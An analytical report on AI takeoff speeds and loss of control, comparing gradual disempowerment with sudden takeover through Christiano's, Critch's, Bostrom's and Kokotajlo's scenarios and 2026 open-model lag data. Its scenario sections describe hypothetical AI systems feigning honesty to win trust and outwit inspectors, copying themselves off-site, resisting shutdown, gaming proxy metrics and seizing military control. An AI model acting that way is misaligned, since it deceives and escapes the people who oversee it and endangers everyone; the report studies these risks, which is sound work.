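# Why a Slow, Diffuse AI Takeoff Favours Gradual Disempowerment over Sudden Takeover

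## Takeoff, loss of control and the claim to be tested

*Takeoff* is the period in which artificial intelligence (AI) goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. A fast takeoff would last days to months and happen largely inside one or a few projects. A slow takeoff would last years, and people would see its effects on the economy before anyone had built the strongest systems. Researchers who worry about losing control of AI care about the difference because the two cases seem to risk different disasters. The older fear, which fits a fast takeoff, is that a single system with the wrong goals seizes power before anyone can react. For a slow takeoff, some researchers now fear a less dramatic loss of control, in which firms and governments would hand over work and decisions to many AI systems, one reasonable step at a time, until people no longer had much say in how the world runs.

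Whether a slow takeoff shifts the danger from sudden takeover to gradual disempowerment depends on what "slow" means, and people have used the word in several senses.

### Speed, use and ownership

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined the speed of takeoff by how long AI takes to go from matching people to far exceeding them. He called a takeoff fast if it took minutes to days, moderate if it took months or years, and slow if it took decades or centuries. A takeoff of three or four years is therefore moderate by his definition, though later writers usually call it slow.

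How quickly AI improves is a separate question from how deeply people come to rely on it. Tom Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* (2023), written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, distinguishes the takeoff of capabilities from the takeoff of impact and notes that either can be faster than the other. Laboratories might build very strong AI within months while regulation and safety worries keep most of it out of the economy for decades. Or firms might adopt advanced systems with less delay than they adopted weaker ones, so that impact catches up quickly. In Davidson's extreme case, rules prevent almost any economic effect until a *misaligned* AI, one that pursues something other than what its developers or users want, takes over by force.

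*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models drafted and its human authors checked, divides the path from a new capability to its wider effects into three stages. The capability first exists, probably inside the company that developed it. Firms then build it into products and routines, and finally its effects appear in productivity, labour markets or national security. The gaps between stages can be long. In American manufacturing, productivity gains across the sector came two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity. The gaps can also be short, as when ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its launch, although signing up for a tool is far from being unable to run a company's payroll without it. That deeper reliance is what matters for human influence, and it can't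 develop while a model remains in the laboratory.

A takeoff is *diffuse* if many owners hold comparable AI and deploy it widely. A takeoff may end in a *unipolar* world, with one dominant power, or a *multipolar* one, where several compete. A project that gets far enough ahead may gain what Bostrom called a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead large enough for its holder to dominate the world if it chooses. A takeoff's speed does not by definition settle any of this. A state could spend ten years on a secret programme and become the only owner of very strong AI. A laboratory could make a sudden improvement and publish it, and a hundred rivals could copy it within a month. The claim that slow takeoffs tend to be diffuse is about how technology spreads, and it needs its own argument.

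The word "slow" can also mislead readers about calendar time. The forum writer Raemon complained in *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* (2024) that readers take it to mean a longer takeoff, when people who use it often mean only that progress will be smooth. Raemon tentatively guessed that a smooth takeoff would take less calendar time, because AI that is already useful helps to build the next AI. Davidson reached a similar result, that if the requirements for training human-level AI are held fixed, a faster takeoff implies a longer wait for it, because earlier systems do less to speed up progress.

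### Slow takeoff as a growth rate

The best-known definition leaves machine ability aside and looks at the economy. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed it in 2018. As AI Impacts, a research project on AI forecasting, quotes it, a takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. (Similarly, an eight-year doubling should come before a two-year one.)

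If output grows at a constant annual rate g and doubles in n years, then (1 + g)^n = 2, so g = 2^(1/n) − 1. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19 percent a year, and doubling in one year takes 100 percent. In a slow takeoff, the world economy therefore averages about 19 percent annual growth for four years before it first grows 100 percent in a single year.

Growth of 19 percent a year is fast by any ordinary standard. The International Monetary Fund's *World Economic Outlook Update, July 2026* projects world growth of 3.0 percent for 2026 and 3.4 percent for 2027. At 3 percent, output takes more than 23 years to double. The fastest doubling in Davidson's historical table, which begins in 5000 BC, took 15 years and ended in 1977, a growth rate of a little under 5 percent a year. Davidson uses 20 percent growth as the end point for one measure of takeoff, reasoning that people would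 by then be struggling to keep up. Christiano's slow takeoff nearly reaches that rate during its four-year doubling.

The definition also doesn't guarantee much warning. The forum post *a slow takeoff might still look fast* gives an example in which AI is a perfect substitute for human workers, so total output is human output plus AI output, and AI output triples every year. With human output held at 100, the numbers are as follows.

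| Year | AI output | Total output | Growth on the previous year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2 | 101.2 | |
| 1 | 3.7 | 103.7 | 2% |
| 2 | 11.1 | 111.1 | 7% |
| 3 | 33.3 | 133.3 | 20% |
| 4 | 100 | 200 | 50% |
| 5 | 300 | 400 | 100% |

Output almost doubles between year 0 and year 4, and it fully doubles once ordinary human growth, which the table leaves out, is included. The first one-year doubling comes in year 5, so the takeoff passes Christiano's test and counts as slow. Yet AI adds only about two percentage points to growth in year 1, which might be mistaken for ordinary variation, and four years later the world economy doubles in a single year. If the case for gradual disempowerment depends on AI having time to spread and institutions having time to grow dependent on it, a takeoff that is slow only in this sense may provide little of that time.

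In Davidson's reading, Christiano's definition depends mainly on the ratio between successive doubling times. If output doubles in 24 years, then in 8, then in 2, then in 1, the ratios are 3, 4 and 2. Davidson called ratios of 4 or more fast and ratios of 2 or less slow. The best guess in the 2023 report was a couple of ratios of 3 or 4, followed by ratios slightly below 2, with a more than 20 percent chance of at least one ratio above 8. This forecast is uncertain and falls between the fast and slow camps.

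Output is also a late signal. Davidson warned that economic signs may appear only long after dangerous capabilities exist, partly because factories, buildings and machines hold growth back. In the report's growth model, unlimited cognitive labour raises output only about fourfold if physical capital and technology stay fixed. Christiano's definition is a fair measure of how much AI has changed the economy but only a rough measure of how fast AI improves, and it does not measure how widely ownership of AI is spread.

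### Takeover, disempowerment and concentration of power

"Loss of control" is also a broad term. In *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) reviewed its uses and found that some researchers use it to mean a powerful misaligned system breaking out of its developer's laboratory, while others mean a society sliding into dependence on AI over years. They also report a distinction between *active* loss of control, in which an AI works to undermine the people in charge, and *passive* loss of control, in which people stop exercising real oversight.

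A *sudden takeover* happens when a misaligned AI, or a group of them, seizes control within a short period, so the loss of control has an identifiable culprit and date. For example, a model that runs a company's research could secretly copy itself to outside computers and, a month later, disable the power grids and military networks of every state that could shut it down.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) introduced the term for a step-by-step and eventually irreversible loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state, without a coordinated seizure of power. Christiano had sketched a failure of this general kind in 2019. For instance, a government that lives on taxes on AI profits has less reason to listen to citizens whose wages it no longer needs to tax. Those citizens may lose influence even though elections continue and no AI has attacked anyone.

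In *power concentration*, control passes to a few people. A president who has replaced soldiers and officials with AI systems could cancel an election without fear that anyone would refuse an order. Most citizens end up about as powerless as under gradual disempowerment, but a human is still in charge. The remedies therefore differ, because a constitution or a rival faction may restrain a dictator, while nobody directs gradual disempowerment and so there is no one to restrain.

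*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional and multi-agent, which roughly fits this division. But its definition also says that small disruptions weaken society until a critical event sets off a catastrophe. Gradual disempowerment can include such an event but does not need one, so an argument for slow collapse followed by a shock is not necessarily an argument for slow loss of influence.

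### When the loss is permanent

Disempowerment requires more than delegation, which people do constantly. Airline passengers do not fly the aircraft and most voters could not audit a central bank, but it would be odd to call either group disempowered for that reason.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) sets two conditions. Humanity must lose meaningful influence over the long-term course of civilisation, and it must permanently lose any realistic means of restoring it. Neither dependence on AI nor a temporary interruption of control is enough. Both conditions can be met while people remain alive, numerous and prosperous. Influence here means the practical ability, through suitable institutions, to shape important objectives, challenge decisions and revise the arrangements under which AI operates. It does not require supervising every action.

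If a city lets AI systems run its hospitals but keeps trained administrators, usable records and the legal power to cancel the contract, it has only delegated the work. But if the administrators retire without trained successors and the hospitals reorganise around procedures that only the AI can follow, the city council can no longer cancel the contract without patients dying, even though it still has the legal right to. This is still far from permanent disempowerment, because the city could borrow staff from another city. The loss becomes permanent only if no institution anywhere retains the means of recovery.

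Sienicki and Sienicki keep the two losses apart with a pair of quantities. H(t), between 0 and 1, stands for how much effective influence people have at time t. Q is the probability that people avoid permanent loss of influence, given that some hazardous AI-driven process is under way:

Q = P(no permanent loss of agency | hazardous process)

H and Q can change independently. If H is low and Q is high, people are going through a bad period but will probably recover. A high H with a low Q is more insidious, since people still have plenty of say but are likely to lose it for good. Sienicki and Sienicki don't give a calibrated scale for H or estimate Q, so their notation can't be used to work out how likely disempowerment is. It does clarify what a proof would need. Evidence that firms and ministries have handed over decisions bears on H, but showing that the loss is permanent requires explaining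 why nobody could take the decisions back.

They also divide the total probability of an existential outcome E, meaning extinction, irreversible collapse or permanent disempowerment, according to whether a civilisation-scale catastrophe C occurs:

P(E) = P(E and C) + P(E and not C)

Gradual disempowerment can fall under the second term. A risk assessment that covers only catastrophes implicitly sets that term to zero. In gradual disempowerment, people may pass the *point of no return*, after which they can no longer regain control, without anyone noticing.

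### The claim in four premises

The claim that a slow, diffuse takeoff favours gradual disempowerment over sudden takeover rests on four premises:

1. A slower takeoff spreads AI among many owners.
2. Competition makes each owner hand over decisions to AI.
3. Dependence on AI then makes those decisions costly to take back.
4. No single moment or actor offers a place to stop the process.

Each premise supports the argument in a different way, and the argument changes if one of them is false. Without the spread of ownership, a slow takeoff might still end with one dominant project, and the natural worries would be takeover or power concentration. Without competitive pressure, many owners could hold strong AI and keep people in charge of it. If reversal stayed easy, people might lose influence for a time, but the loss would not meet Sienicki and Sienicki's test of permanence. If there were an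 obvious place to intervene, a government or an alliance could use the years that a slow takeoff provides to do so.

Any of these premises could fail. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that recent gradual scenarios describe a society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, and that they include only feedback that makes matters worse. Strikes, bans and electoral revolts are also feedback. The objection is strongest against the last two premises, because organised resistance could keep old ways of working alive and create a stopping point where none existed before.

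The four premises concern which failure is most likely, and they do not show that a slow takeoff is more dangerous overall. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a fast takeoff carries a 20 percent risk of sudden takeover and a 5 percent risk of gradual disempowerment, while a slow one carries risks of 5 and 10 percent. Gradual disempowerment is then the most likely failure in a slow takeoff, but the total risk is 15 percent, compared with 25 percent in a fast one. If the slow takeoff's risk of gradual disempowerment were 30 percent instead, that would still be its most likely failure, but its total risk would be 35 percent.

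There are good reasons to think that a fast takeoff has dangers of its own. According to the forum post *Redefining Fast Takeoff* (2019), Bostrom expected a slow takeoff to be reasonably safe because humanity would have time to coordinate and solve the alignment problem. Davidson likewise expected a faster takeoff to leave less time to respond to clear evidence of danger. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) adds that rapid upheaval in labour markets would likely be costly and that laws and regulators tend to lag behind. Someone could accept all of this and prefer a slow takeoff, yet still think that gradual disempowerment is the failure to prepare for if one comes. This report tests only the claim about which failure is most likely in a slow takeoff.

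Even that claim has a weak and a strong version. In the weak version, gradual disempowerment becomes the more likely failure only because takeover becomes less likely. In the invented example, this would happen if a slow takeoff carried a 3 percent risk of takeover and left the risk of disempowerment at 5 percent, the same as under a fast one. The four premises, if they hold, support the strong version, in which the added years make gradual disempowerment more probable than it would otherwise have been, through wider ownership and deeper dependence.

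## Why a slower takeoff spreads AI among many owners (2014–2019)

The idea that a slower takeoff spreads AI among many owners goes back to Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Bostrom compared the length of the takeoff with the leading project's head start over its nearest rival. If the takeoff lasts a week and the rival is six months behind, the leader finishes before the rival begins and probably gains a decisive strategic advantage. If the takeoff lasts thirty years, a six-month lead hardly matters, because many projects go through it at the same time. Bostrom thought a takeoff lasting months or a few years could lead to either outcome.

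Bostrom estimated typical head starts from six technologies that the United States and the Soviet Union raced to build, including the fission bomb, the first satellites and the intercontinental missile. The second country followed the first by roughly 1 to 60 months, and three of the six gaps were about four months or less. These gaps are longer than a fast takeoff in Bostrom's sense and shorter than a slow one. Spies and published work often helped the country that was behind, and its rival's success showed that the technology was possible. Some older secrets lasted much longer (China held a monopoly on silk for more than two thousand years), but the Cold War record gives some reason to expect that rivals would catch up within years, though not within weeks.

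But one project may still finish its takeoff well before others that are in takeoff at the same time. Bostrom imagined a one-year takeoff in which the leading project is six months ahead of its nearest rival. An AI takes nine months to reach the *crossover*, the point at which it contributes more to its own improvement than everyone outside it does, and three more months to become vastly superhuman. The leader's AI becomes vastly superhuman three months before the rival's reaches the crossover, and the leader could use that time to disable the rival for good. A takeoff can look slow for most of its length and still produce a single winner if the last stretch is short compared with the head start.

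### An economy that no longer needs people

If nobody wins, the world stays multipolar, which Bostrom did not find reassuring. *Superintelligence 17*, an instalment of an online reading group on the book, summarises the argument. It starts from a world with cheap machine substitutes for human workers, quick adoption, little regulation and secure property rights. An employer won't pay a person much more than it costs to run a machine that does the same job, so wages fall to about that cost, which may be less than a person needs to live on. Something similar happened to horses, which carriages and ploughs made more useful for centuries before cars and tractors replaced them.

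Capital, which includes the AI systems, then earns nearly all the income. People who own some of it become very rich, and everyone else depends on charity or redistribution. Even generous redistribution might not last. If every new person or digital mind receives an allowance from a common pool, the population will tend to grow until the allowance is barely enough to live on. Digital minds could make this happen sooner, because software can copy itself far faster than people can have children.

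The economist Tyler Cowen, whom the reading group quotes, rejects the first step and expects smart machines always to complement human workers. In his view, a doctor might become more like a motivator and friend, and people who grow rich by working with machines would pay well for personal services. The group replies that once a machine can do everything a person can, it is hard to imagine anyone paying the person more than the machine costs to run. The outcome depends on whether people will still want some things specifically from other people, and how much they will pay for them.

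In Bostrom's bleakest version, digital minds that lack enjoyment, play and perhaps consciousness may eventually outcompete those that have them. The extreme result would be a rich, technologically advanced economy with nobody in it to benefit, which Bostrom compared to a Disneyland without children. This is much more speculative than the argument about wages, since it depends on minds competing better without consciousness, and nobody knows whether they would.

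The blogger Scott Alexander reached a similar conclusion in *Ascended Economy?* (2016) by considering ordinary business decisions. His example is a company that makes batteries for electric cars. The people in it want to feed a family or buy a yacht, and the batteries end up in a car that takes a child to football practice. Then the company replaces its inventor with a design algorithm, its workers with robots and its chief executive with a program that runs businesses better. Each replacement raises profits. Later an automated fund buys the shares, and the batteries go into lorries that carry raw materials between automated firms. If this happens everywhere, firms build mines, roads and factories to supply one another, and output grows without serving any human purpose.

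Alexander took seriously the objection that companies need customers. Some companies sell to people and others sell to those companies, so every supply chain should end with a human buyer, and every chain of ownership with a human investor. For people to drop out, firms would have to form a closed loop. In the simplest case, one firm turns steel into mining robots, another uses the robots to produce steel, and each accepts the other's product as payment. Nobody has much reason to finance such a loop, and Alexander thought it could arise only by accident, perhaps because small distortions add up across a hundred layers of firms between a mine and a person. The essay mentions two pricing algorithms that once drove the price of a book on fly genetics above 20 million dollars, but this is a weak precedent, because raising a book's price doesn't create a self-sustaining business.

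Alexander didn't expect an ascended economy, thinking that an intelligence explosion in a laboratory would probably produce superintelligence before anyone could build an economy around it. The ascended economy was a guess about what would happen without such an explosion, and Alexander supposed that its first few years would probably not be bad. The essay thus already links the speed of takeoff to the kind of failure, with fast progress leading to a sudden event and slower progress to a gradual loss of human control.

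### The arithmetic of a head start

Both scenarios require that no project gets far ahead, and some simple arithmetic shows when that is likely. Suppose capability doubles every d months, and the leader is L months ahead of a rival on the same path. After t months the leader's capability is proportional to 2^(t/d) and the rival's to 2^((t − L)/d). Dividing one by the other gives the leader's advantage:

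advantage = 2^(L/d)

With a lead of six months, the advantage depends heavily on the doubling time.

| Doubling time (d) | Advantage from a six-month lead |
|---|---|
| 1 month | 64 times |
| 3 months | 4 times |
| 6 months | 2 times |
| 12 months | 1.41 times |
| 24 months | 1.19 times |

With a doubling time of 24 months, even the longest gap in Bostrom's six races, 60 months, would give the leader less than a sixfold advantage. This calculation restates Bostrom's comparison of takeoff length with head start.

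The formula treats d as constant, which hides the danger in the one-year example. Bostrom also gave an illustrative model in which an AI's capability doubles every 18 months until the crossover. The next doubling takes 7.5 months, and just under 18 months after the crossover the AI is a thousand times as capable as it was then. Suppose a rival follows the same path six months behind. When the leader reaches the crossover, it is only about 1.26 times as capable as the rival. When the leader has grown a thousandfold from that point, it is still six months ahead, but it is now about 260 times as capable as the rival, which has grown less than fourfold since its own crossover.

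The formula leaves out other factors, including copying, which usually shortens L. Bostrom compared a follower to a cyclist in the leader's slipstream, who saves effort while close behind but loses the shelter after falling too far back. Copying might shorten L less when AI systems do the research than when humans do, because AI systems have no grievances for a competitor to exploit and can't leave for a better salary.

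Another is spending power. A project can have much better technology than anyone else and still be tiny beside the rest of the world. One estimate considered in the discussion under Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014) is that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need something like a 10,000-fold rise in productivity to outcompete everyone else. One participant objected that the team could aim at a smaller target, such as the world's armed forces, or steal. Christiano replied that a 1,000-fold rise would still leave the team smaller than the world's militaries, and that states seem more likely to confiscate a dominant firm's assets than the firm is to get away with stealing theirs. On these figures, the factor of 64 in the first row of the table would be far too little for a small company but might be more than enough for a large state.

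A small lead can still decide the outcome when success depends on crossing a threshold. An AI only 1.19 times as good as its rivals at finding software flaws might be the first to find one that gives it access to every rival's data centre. Conversely, a 64-fold advantage may be worth very little in a task where the runner-up already does almost as well as anyone could.

The number of owners can also change without any change in technology. Bostrom expected that governments, once they believed a takeoff was coming, would try to nationalise any project on their territory that seemed close to one. Ten companies with equally capable AI could become one state programme in a month. This complicates the first premise, because although a slow takeoff keeps technical leads small, it also gives governments more warning and more time to nationalise projects, and gives companies more time to merge.

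### Kokotajlo's objection and retraction

In August 2019 the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argued that even a soft takeoff, meaning something like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster, could lead to a decisive strategic advantage. During and after the Industrial Revolution, a technological lead of 30 years was plausibly enough to dominate everyone else. In a soft takeoff, the lead that a project needs should shrink in proportion to the faster progress, to between 0.3 and 3 years. Leads of that size are fairly common, so some project might well start the takeoff with one. It would then have to keep the lead for a few years, which it could do by hoarding its discoveries. Spies would have only those few years to steal from a single well-guarded company, rather than decades to steal from a whole economy as they did in the Industrial Revolution.

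Kokotajlo withdrew this argument in January 2021, in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (decisive strategic advantage). He had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. Suppose a company has 100 discoveries that its rivals lack, and the rivals make 100 discoveries a year. The company is one year ahead. If AI speeds up everyone's research tenfold, the rivals make 1,000 discoveries a year, and the same 100 discoveries put the company only about five weeks ahead. To stay a year ahead, it would have to keep 1,000 discoveries secret.

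Kokotajlo compared two AI projects to identical cars accelerating onto a motorway, one three seconds behind the other. If each project relies only on its own discoveries, the distance between the cars grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. If 90 percent of the leader's new ideas come from public research, it is as though a strong wind were pushing both cars equally. The distance still grows a little, but the gap in seconds shrinks dramatically.

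So L and d don't vary independently. If research speeds up tenfold, so that d falls from 24 months to 2.4 and the leader's head start falls from 6 months to 0.6, L/d stays at 0.25 and the advantage stays at 1.19 times. Faster progress makes the leader dominant only if its lead doesn't shrink in months, which requires it to produce most of the relevant progress itself. A fast takeoff inside one laboratory meets this condition because the laboratory's own AI does the research, but a diffuse takeoff does not. Kokotajlo, replying to a comment on the review, wrote of a "strong automatic force" against decisive advantage to the extent that a takeoff is distributed.

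That is good support for the first premise, but the effect comes from shared research, so it would not reduce the lead of a secret state programme that made its own discoveries.

Kokotajlo also kept much of the original case. The review still includes the claims that the necessary lead shrinks as progress speeds up and that leads of that size are common. In it, Kokotajlo adds that one corporation would probably gain a decisive advantage if it did 30 percent of strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years. That figure is a judgement not derived from a model, but it is far below a monopoly. Kokotajlo also thought that a company could take over a government without a war, through lobbying and activism enhanced by its own technology, perhaps after its AI systems had taken over the company. Christiano doubted that a corporation could pull far enough ahead but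 agreed that a major power plausibly could. Kokotajlo admitted to being confused by history, since power has changed hands suddenly many times even though, in the model, large leads are hard to keep. By 2021, the disaster Kokotajlo found most plausible was closer to one of Christiano's scenarios, in which many automated systems fail together.

### The gap between leaders and followers in 2026

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures L for one kind of follower, the *open-weight* model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. The delay between the best closed model and an equally good open one shows how quickly a capability spreads beyond its first developers. The paper compares scores on a common index of AI progress. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched the score that the best publicly available closed model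 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Several earlier flagship open models were between two and six months behind when they came out. Llama 3.1 405B, from 2024, was only 71 days behind, so the gap has not steadily closed.

The delay is longer in cybersecurity. In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) estimated it at six to seven months in *The Epoch Brief*, the research group Epoch AI's newsletter. GLM-5.3, the best open model on Epoch's cybersecurity index, scored 160, which placed it between closed models released in March and April. The best closed models had reached 171. Some of these scores rest on only a few tests. Britain's AI Security Institute found a similar gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*.

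The measured gap also depends on the choice of test. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and found open models four to six months behind on public tests but eight to ten months behind on tests whose questions are secret. This may be because developers of open models tune them more closely to public tests, in which case the shorter estimates understate the gap.

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) provides both numbers the formula needs. It measures capability by the length of task a model completes half the time. On that measure, open models are about 4.4 months behind, and closed models double their task length every 5.5 months. Closed models can therefore complete tasks 2^(4.4/5.5), or about 1.74, times as long. Mozilla also estimates a shorter doubling time for open models, 3.9 months, and if both rates held, open models would catch up in less than a year. Epoch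 AI's *Open-weight models* series shows no such narrowing in the recent past, with an average gap of about three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026.

A 1.74-fold advantage is far smaller than a 64-fold one, and closed developers are even closer to one another. In October, models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all scored between 166 and 169 on Epoch's general index. At the current pace of progress, followers keep up with leaders, roughly as the first premise predicts. But these figures come from a single period in which the pace was roughly constant, so they can't show what would happen if it changed. If doubling times fell to a month and followers remained three months behind, the leader would have an eightfold advantage.

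The public figures probably also understate the lead. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. If a laboratory used its best model internally for three months before releasing it, a public gap of three months would really be six, and the laboratory could use the model during those extra months to help build its successor. Kokotajlo described the same kind of hoarding, but of single ideas rather than whole models. Closed developers may also gain an advantage from their customers. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that they could train their models directly on users' feedback, which a developer with few users can't do.

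Computing power is also far less evenly spread than model quality. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in a later issue of *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72 percent of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022, and about 10 percent to China. A company in a third country can download Kimi K3.1 Pro for free, but it can't run a million copies without the chips. The American share is well above the 30 percent of research that worried Kokotajlo, although computing power is only a rough guide to research. Several competing companies also own the chips. The first premise looks fairly safe while those companies compete, but much weaker if the American government takes control of them. Even Christiano thought one power might pull ahead in that case.

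## Failures with no single culprit (2019–2021)

If no project pulls far ahead, many firms and governments will run comparable AI, and none will be able to dominate the rest. It is less obvious how people could lose control in such a world, because no single winner would take it from them. Christiano and another AI researcher, Andrew Critch, each described ways this might still happen.

Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) tells a two-part story of AI failure in place of the stereotype of a powerful, malicious AI that surprises its creators. In Part I, society slowly loses control of its direction. In Part II, a slow build-up ends in sudden breakdown. Both parts assume that companies and governments deploy AI widely and that researchers have not solved *intent alignment*, the problem of getting an AI to try to do what its operators want.

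### Measures that drift away from aims

A campaign that wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work. Helping Bob decide whether Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants is much harder, because no one can quickly measure whether the help succeeded. Part I is based on this difference. Goals that people can measure over short periods are already easier to reach than goals that are hard to measure, and Christiano expected machine learning to widen this gap because it tries enormous numbers of strategies and keeps those that score well.

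People will therefore give AI systems stand-ins for what they want, such as profit instead of value to customers, or fewer complaints instead of safety. At first, improving the stand-in also serves the original aim. A police force that uses AI to reduce reported crime may begin by catching more burglars. Once it has caught the careless ones, the easiest way to lower the figure further may be to hide failures and intimidate people who complain. Companies would similarly drift towards manipulating customers and capturing regulators. Investors who tried to use their profits to change the world would end up surrounded by advisers who only convinced them that they had changed it.

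Christiano expected people to notice bad measures, replace them and ban the worst practices, and he thought this would work for a while. But as the system became more complicated, designing better measures would become too hard for people alone, so they would hand that job to AI as well, and the AI doing it would need a measure of its own. The city with the automated police might train an automated auditor to find suppressed complaints, then judge the auditor by how many residents trust it. The auditor could raise that number by finding complaints or by reassuring people. Eventually, the combined efforts of millions of systems, each pursuing a simple target, would obstruct large attempts at reform.

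There may be no single moment when people agree that things have gone wrong. Many would vaguely sense a problem and push for reform without knowing quite what to reform. A state that significantly slowed AI would fall behind economically and militarily. Educated people would be divided, because people would be getting richer for a while and the AI systems' behaviour would look much like corporate lobbying. People could disagree in good faith about whether the systems' purposes were any worse than those of shareholders or corrupt officials.

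Part I contains early versions of the second, third and fourth premises: competition punishes whoever stops, repair becomes too difficult, and the loss has no specific date. The premise about repair is the weakest. Christiano gave a reason to think that people would fall behind, but he did not estimate how fast measures drift or how fast people can improve them. If the improvements kept pace with the drift, the loss he described would not follow.

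### How a slow build-up can end suddenly

Part II adds systems that seek influence for themselves. Training keeps whatever behaviour scores well, and a system that understands the world and seeks influence will score well too, because good scores lead people to deploy it and give it more responsibility. Its results look the same as those of a system that only tries to do the job.

Christiano didn't know how often training would produce influence-seeking systems. They might be common, because influence is useful for many different goals, while the intended goal is a narrow target. But training changes a system gradually, and might reach roughly the intended behaviour while the system is still too simple to benefit from seeking influence. Even then, a later, more sophisticated version could raise its score by seeking influence slightly more, just as it could by understanding the job slightly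 better. Christiano thought it very plausible that influence-seeking would appear by default, and possible, though less likely, that it would appear almost every time even if developers tried seriously to prevent it.

Getting rid of influence-seekers would require someone who could recognize them. If people give more responsibility to systems that seem honest, seeming honest becomes the best way to gain influence. Once the systems can outthink human inspectors, the inspectors will need AI to help them, and that AI will be under the same pressure to seem honest.

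For a long time these systems would have good reason to behave well. They would earn money for their owners and give sensible policy advice so that people consulted them more. Occasionally one would fail badly. An automated company might take the money and disappear, or a law enforcement system might defend itself when officials tried to shut it down. Such incidents could serve as warnings, but if people catch the small failures early, they may never see a medium-sized one, and without it they may not agree to an expensive remedy.

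Meanwhile, reliance on automation grows until society could not recover from many systems failing at once. From then on, an influence-seeker gains more by preparing for the aftermath than by cooperating. The failure would probably come during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack, because recovery first becomes impossible when society is already weak. A few automated systems react badly to the shock and make it worse. That pushes other systems further from their training conditions, and they start to fail too, while frightened people stop doing their jobs. The first few days might look like an ordinary industrial accident, but powerful influence-seeking systems remain afterwards, and people probably can't remove them.

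The same loss could happen without any visible disaster. Military leaders might issue an order and find that their automated forces do not carry it out. They would want to respond at once, but could only do so through the same systems.

Part II therefore ends in a sudden takeover after a slow, diffuse takeoff, and the years of growing dependence make that takeover possible. This is a problem for anyone who expects gradual disempowerment to replace sudden takeover when AI develops slowly, because gradual disempowerment may lead to sudden takeover.

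### How long the gradual part lasts

In the discussion under *What failure looks like*, the researcher Carl Shulman complained that its wording misled readers about how the story ends. A Vox article had described Part I as human irrelevance without extinction, but Shulman thought that in both parts AI systems would end up controlling armies that humanity could not defeat. Christiano agreed that there had been a miscommunication. He thought that in Part I developers could probably build systems that actually avoid killing people, for instance by training them to produce outcomes that look acceptable on video. But a takeover would follow, perhaps about a year later, because technology would be advancing extremely fast by then. Christiano remarked that if there is a Dyson sphere (a vast array of solar collectors around a star) in 2050, it isn't clear that anyone will care what happened in 2048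 and 2049.

Christiano emphasised Part I because it was the last period in which people could still have changed the outcome. On this timetable, gradual disempowerment and sudden takeover are two stages of the same failure. It ends in a takeover, but for prevention the point of no return matters more, and that comes earlier, while society is still peaceful and people are getting richer.

Shulman doubted that the gradual stage could last. He argued that people with fairly well-aligned AI would immediately use it to build better-aligned AI and to reverse harms such as the manipulation of social media users for clicks. If they had already lost the power to reverse such harms, they would go on to lose nearly everything. Shulman therefore expected one extreme or the other, except possibly for a patchwork in which some states fell to their own AI systems while others kept theirs under control.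 This objection is stronger against gradual disempowerment as a lasting condition than as a route to something worse.

Neither took failure for granted. Christiano's median outcome was that people would solve intent alignment well enough to avoid catastrophe. In a 2021 interview on the AXRP podcast, he guessed that failure to align AI makes the future 10 or 20 percent worse in expectation, which already accounts for the chance that alignment succeeds.

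Christiano wrote in 2019 that a faster takeoff makes broad deployment less likely, and that if takeoff is fast enough, the likely failure looks more like the stereotype of a sudden takeover. The same basic problems would occur, but within an AI laboratory instead of across the world. For example, automated researchers could learn to produce results that please a laboratory's managers, or quietly gain influence over its computers, before any of them were deployed in the wider economy. Christiano thought fast progress made these problems worse, but they frightened him even if the world had several years to deal with them.

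### The production web

Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) centres on competition between companies. The main story begins with software that analyses a company's finances and communications and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers discover that the software can manage their staff directly. Companies that don't use it fall behind, so it spreads through nearly every industry and replaces managers at many levels, sometimes including the chief executive.

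The most automated companies negotiate and deliver faster than others and begin to trade mainly with one another. Firms in materials, property, construction and utilities join manufacturers whose robots can build almost anything. Together they form a *production web* that needs nothing from outside companies, much like Alexander's ascended economy. One of the firms develops a software engineer that can improve the management software. Within a few years, most human workers have left with generous retirement packages.

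Each company is roughly trying to maximise production in its own industry, but its real objectives lie in a large, opaque set of parameters left over from the early days of the software. The companies switch to digital currencies because banks are too slow, and regulators lose the paper trail. Board members can't tell whether the companies are serving people or merely keeping them content. Courts are little help because antitrust law, as Critch describes it, is based on harm to consumers, and consumers are enjoying plentiful, cheap goods.

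Eventually everyone realises that the companies' objectives are incompatible with human survival. By then the factories are well defended, and people depend on them for basic needs. The companies no longer have to please anyone, and they gradually use up the farmland, drinking water and oxygen that people need but machines don't.

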